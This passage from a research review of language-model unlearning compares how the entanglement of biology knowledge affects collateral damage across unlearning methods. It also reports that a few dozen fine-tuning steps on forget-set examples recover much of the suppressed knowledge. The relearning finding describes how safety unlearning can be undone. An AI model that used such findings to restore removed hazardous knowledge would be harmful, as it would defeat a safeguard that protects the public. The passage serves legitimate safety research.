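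WGA gives the clearest evidence. The three less entangled models all did better than the three more entangled ones, and the ordinary model had the most collateral damage at every level of forgetting. RMU's results follow this pattern less closely, because the model with 20 percent SGTM training did about as well as the less entangled group. RMU's collateral damage was also about a hundredth of WDR's, so a fourfold difference was small in absolute terms.

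The researchers also measured the damage to the models' knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science, fields close to biology that the unlearning methods were not set up to protect. With WGA, the ordinary model again lost about four times as much as the less entangled ones. With WDR, the models ranked in the same order, but their error ranges overlapped. With RMU, there was no clear order.

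This is the most direct support so far for the overlap claim. The unlearning methods, data and architecture stayed the same, but the side effects varied with how much storage biology knowledge shared with other knowledge. If additive writes made these side effects unavoidable, they would have been about the same in every model.

### Separating entanglement from the rest of the training

Wybitul and colleagues concede that their training may have changed other things besides entanglement. SGTM also concentrates biology knowledge in particular weights, so the less entangled models probably stored it more locally. Either lower entanglement or more local storage could make unlearning easier. They also trained only one model at each level of entanglement. Repeating the unlearning with five random seeds reduces the uncertainty about the unlearning, but not about chance differences between the six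 models.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, separated representations without assigning knowledge to particular weights. They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to move its activity on forget text away from its activity on retain text. This step did not directly penalize the model for producing the forget answers. They then applied SimNPO. The combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.771, compared with 0.734 for SimNPO alone with the same total amount of training. With NPO in place of SimNPO, the score was 0.704 with the first step and 0.654 without it.

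This supports the overlap claim with a different kind of intervention, but the preparation alone roughly halved a measure of how easily the model could complete the forget answers, from 0.890 to 0.434, before SimNPO began. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the preparation itself rather than from easier forgetting afterwards.

Tang and Khanna also tested relearning, which Wybitul and colleagues did not. They separated the representations during unlearning instead of beforehand, then fine-tuned each model on 40 examples from the forget set. Within 32 steps, a model treated with SimNPO alone had regained 53 percent of what it had lost, although Fan and colleagues had presented SimNPO as robust to such attacks. Separation slowed relearning after SimNPO and gradient difference but did not prevent it. After NPO, the model relearned very little with or without separation. Reducing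 overlap may therefore make unlearning more durable as well as limit its side effects, but even a well-separated model can keep knowledge that an unlearning method only suppresses.

None of these experiments varied the stream, so they can't show that it has no effect. Even the least entangled models lost some retained performance, and the oracle with precise knowledge of the location still leaked some data. Overlap that remained after training or the unlearning methods themselves could explain those failures, but the additive stream may also contribute. The stream could also make overlap more harmful, in which case a model with a different residual design would be damaged less at the same level of entanglement. Measuring that would require training each residual design at several levels of entanglement.
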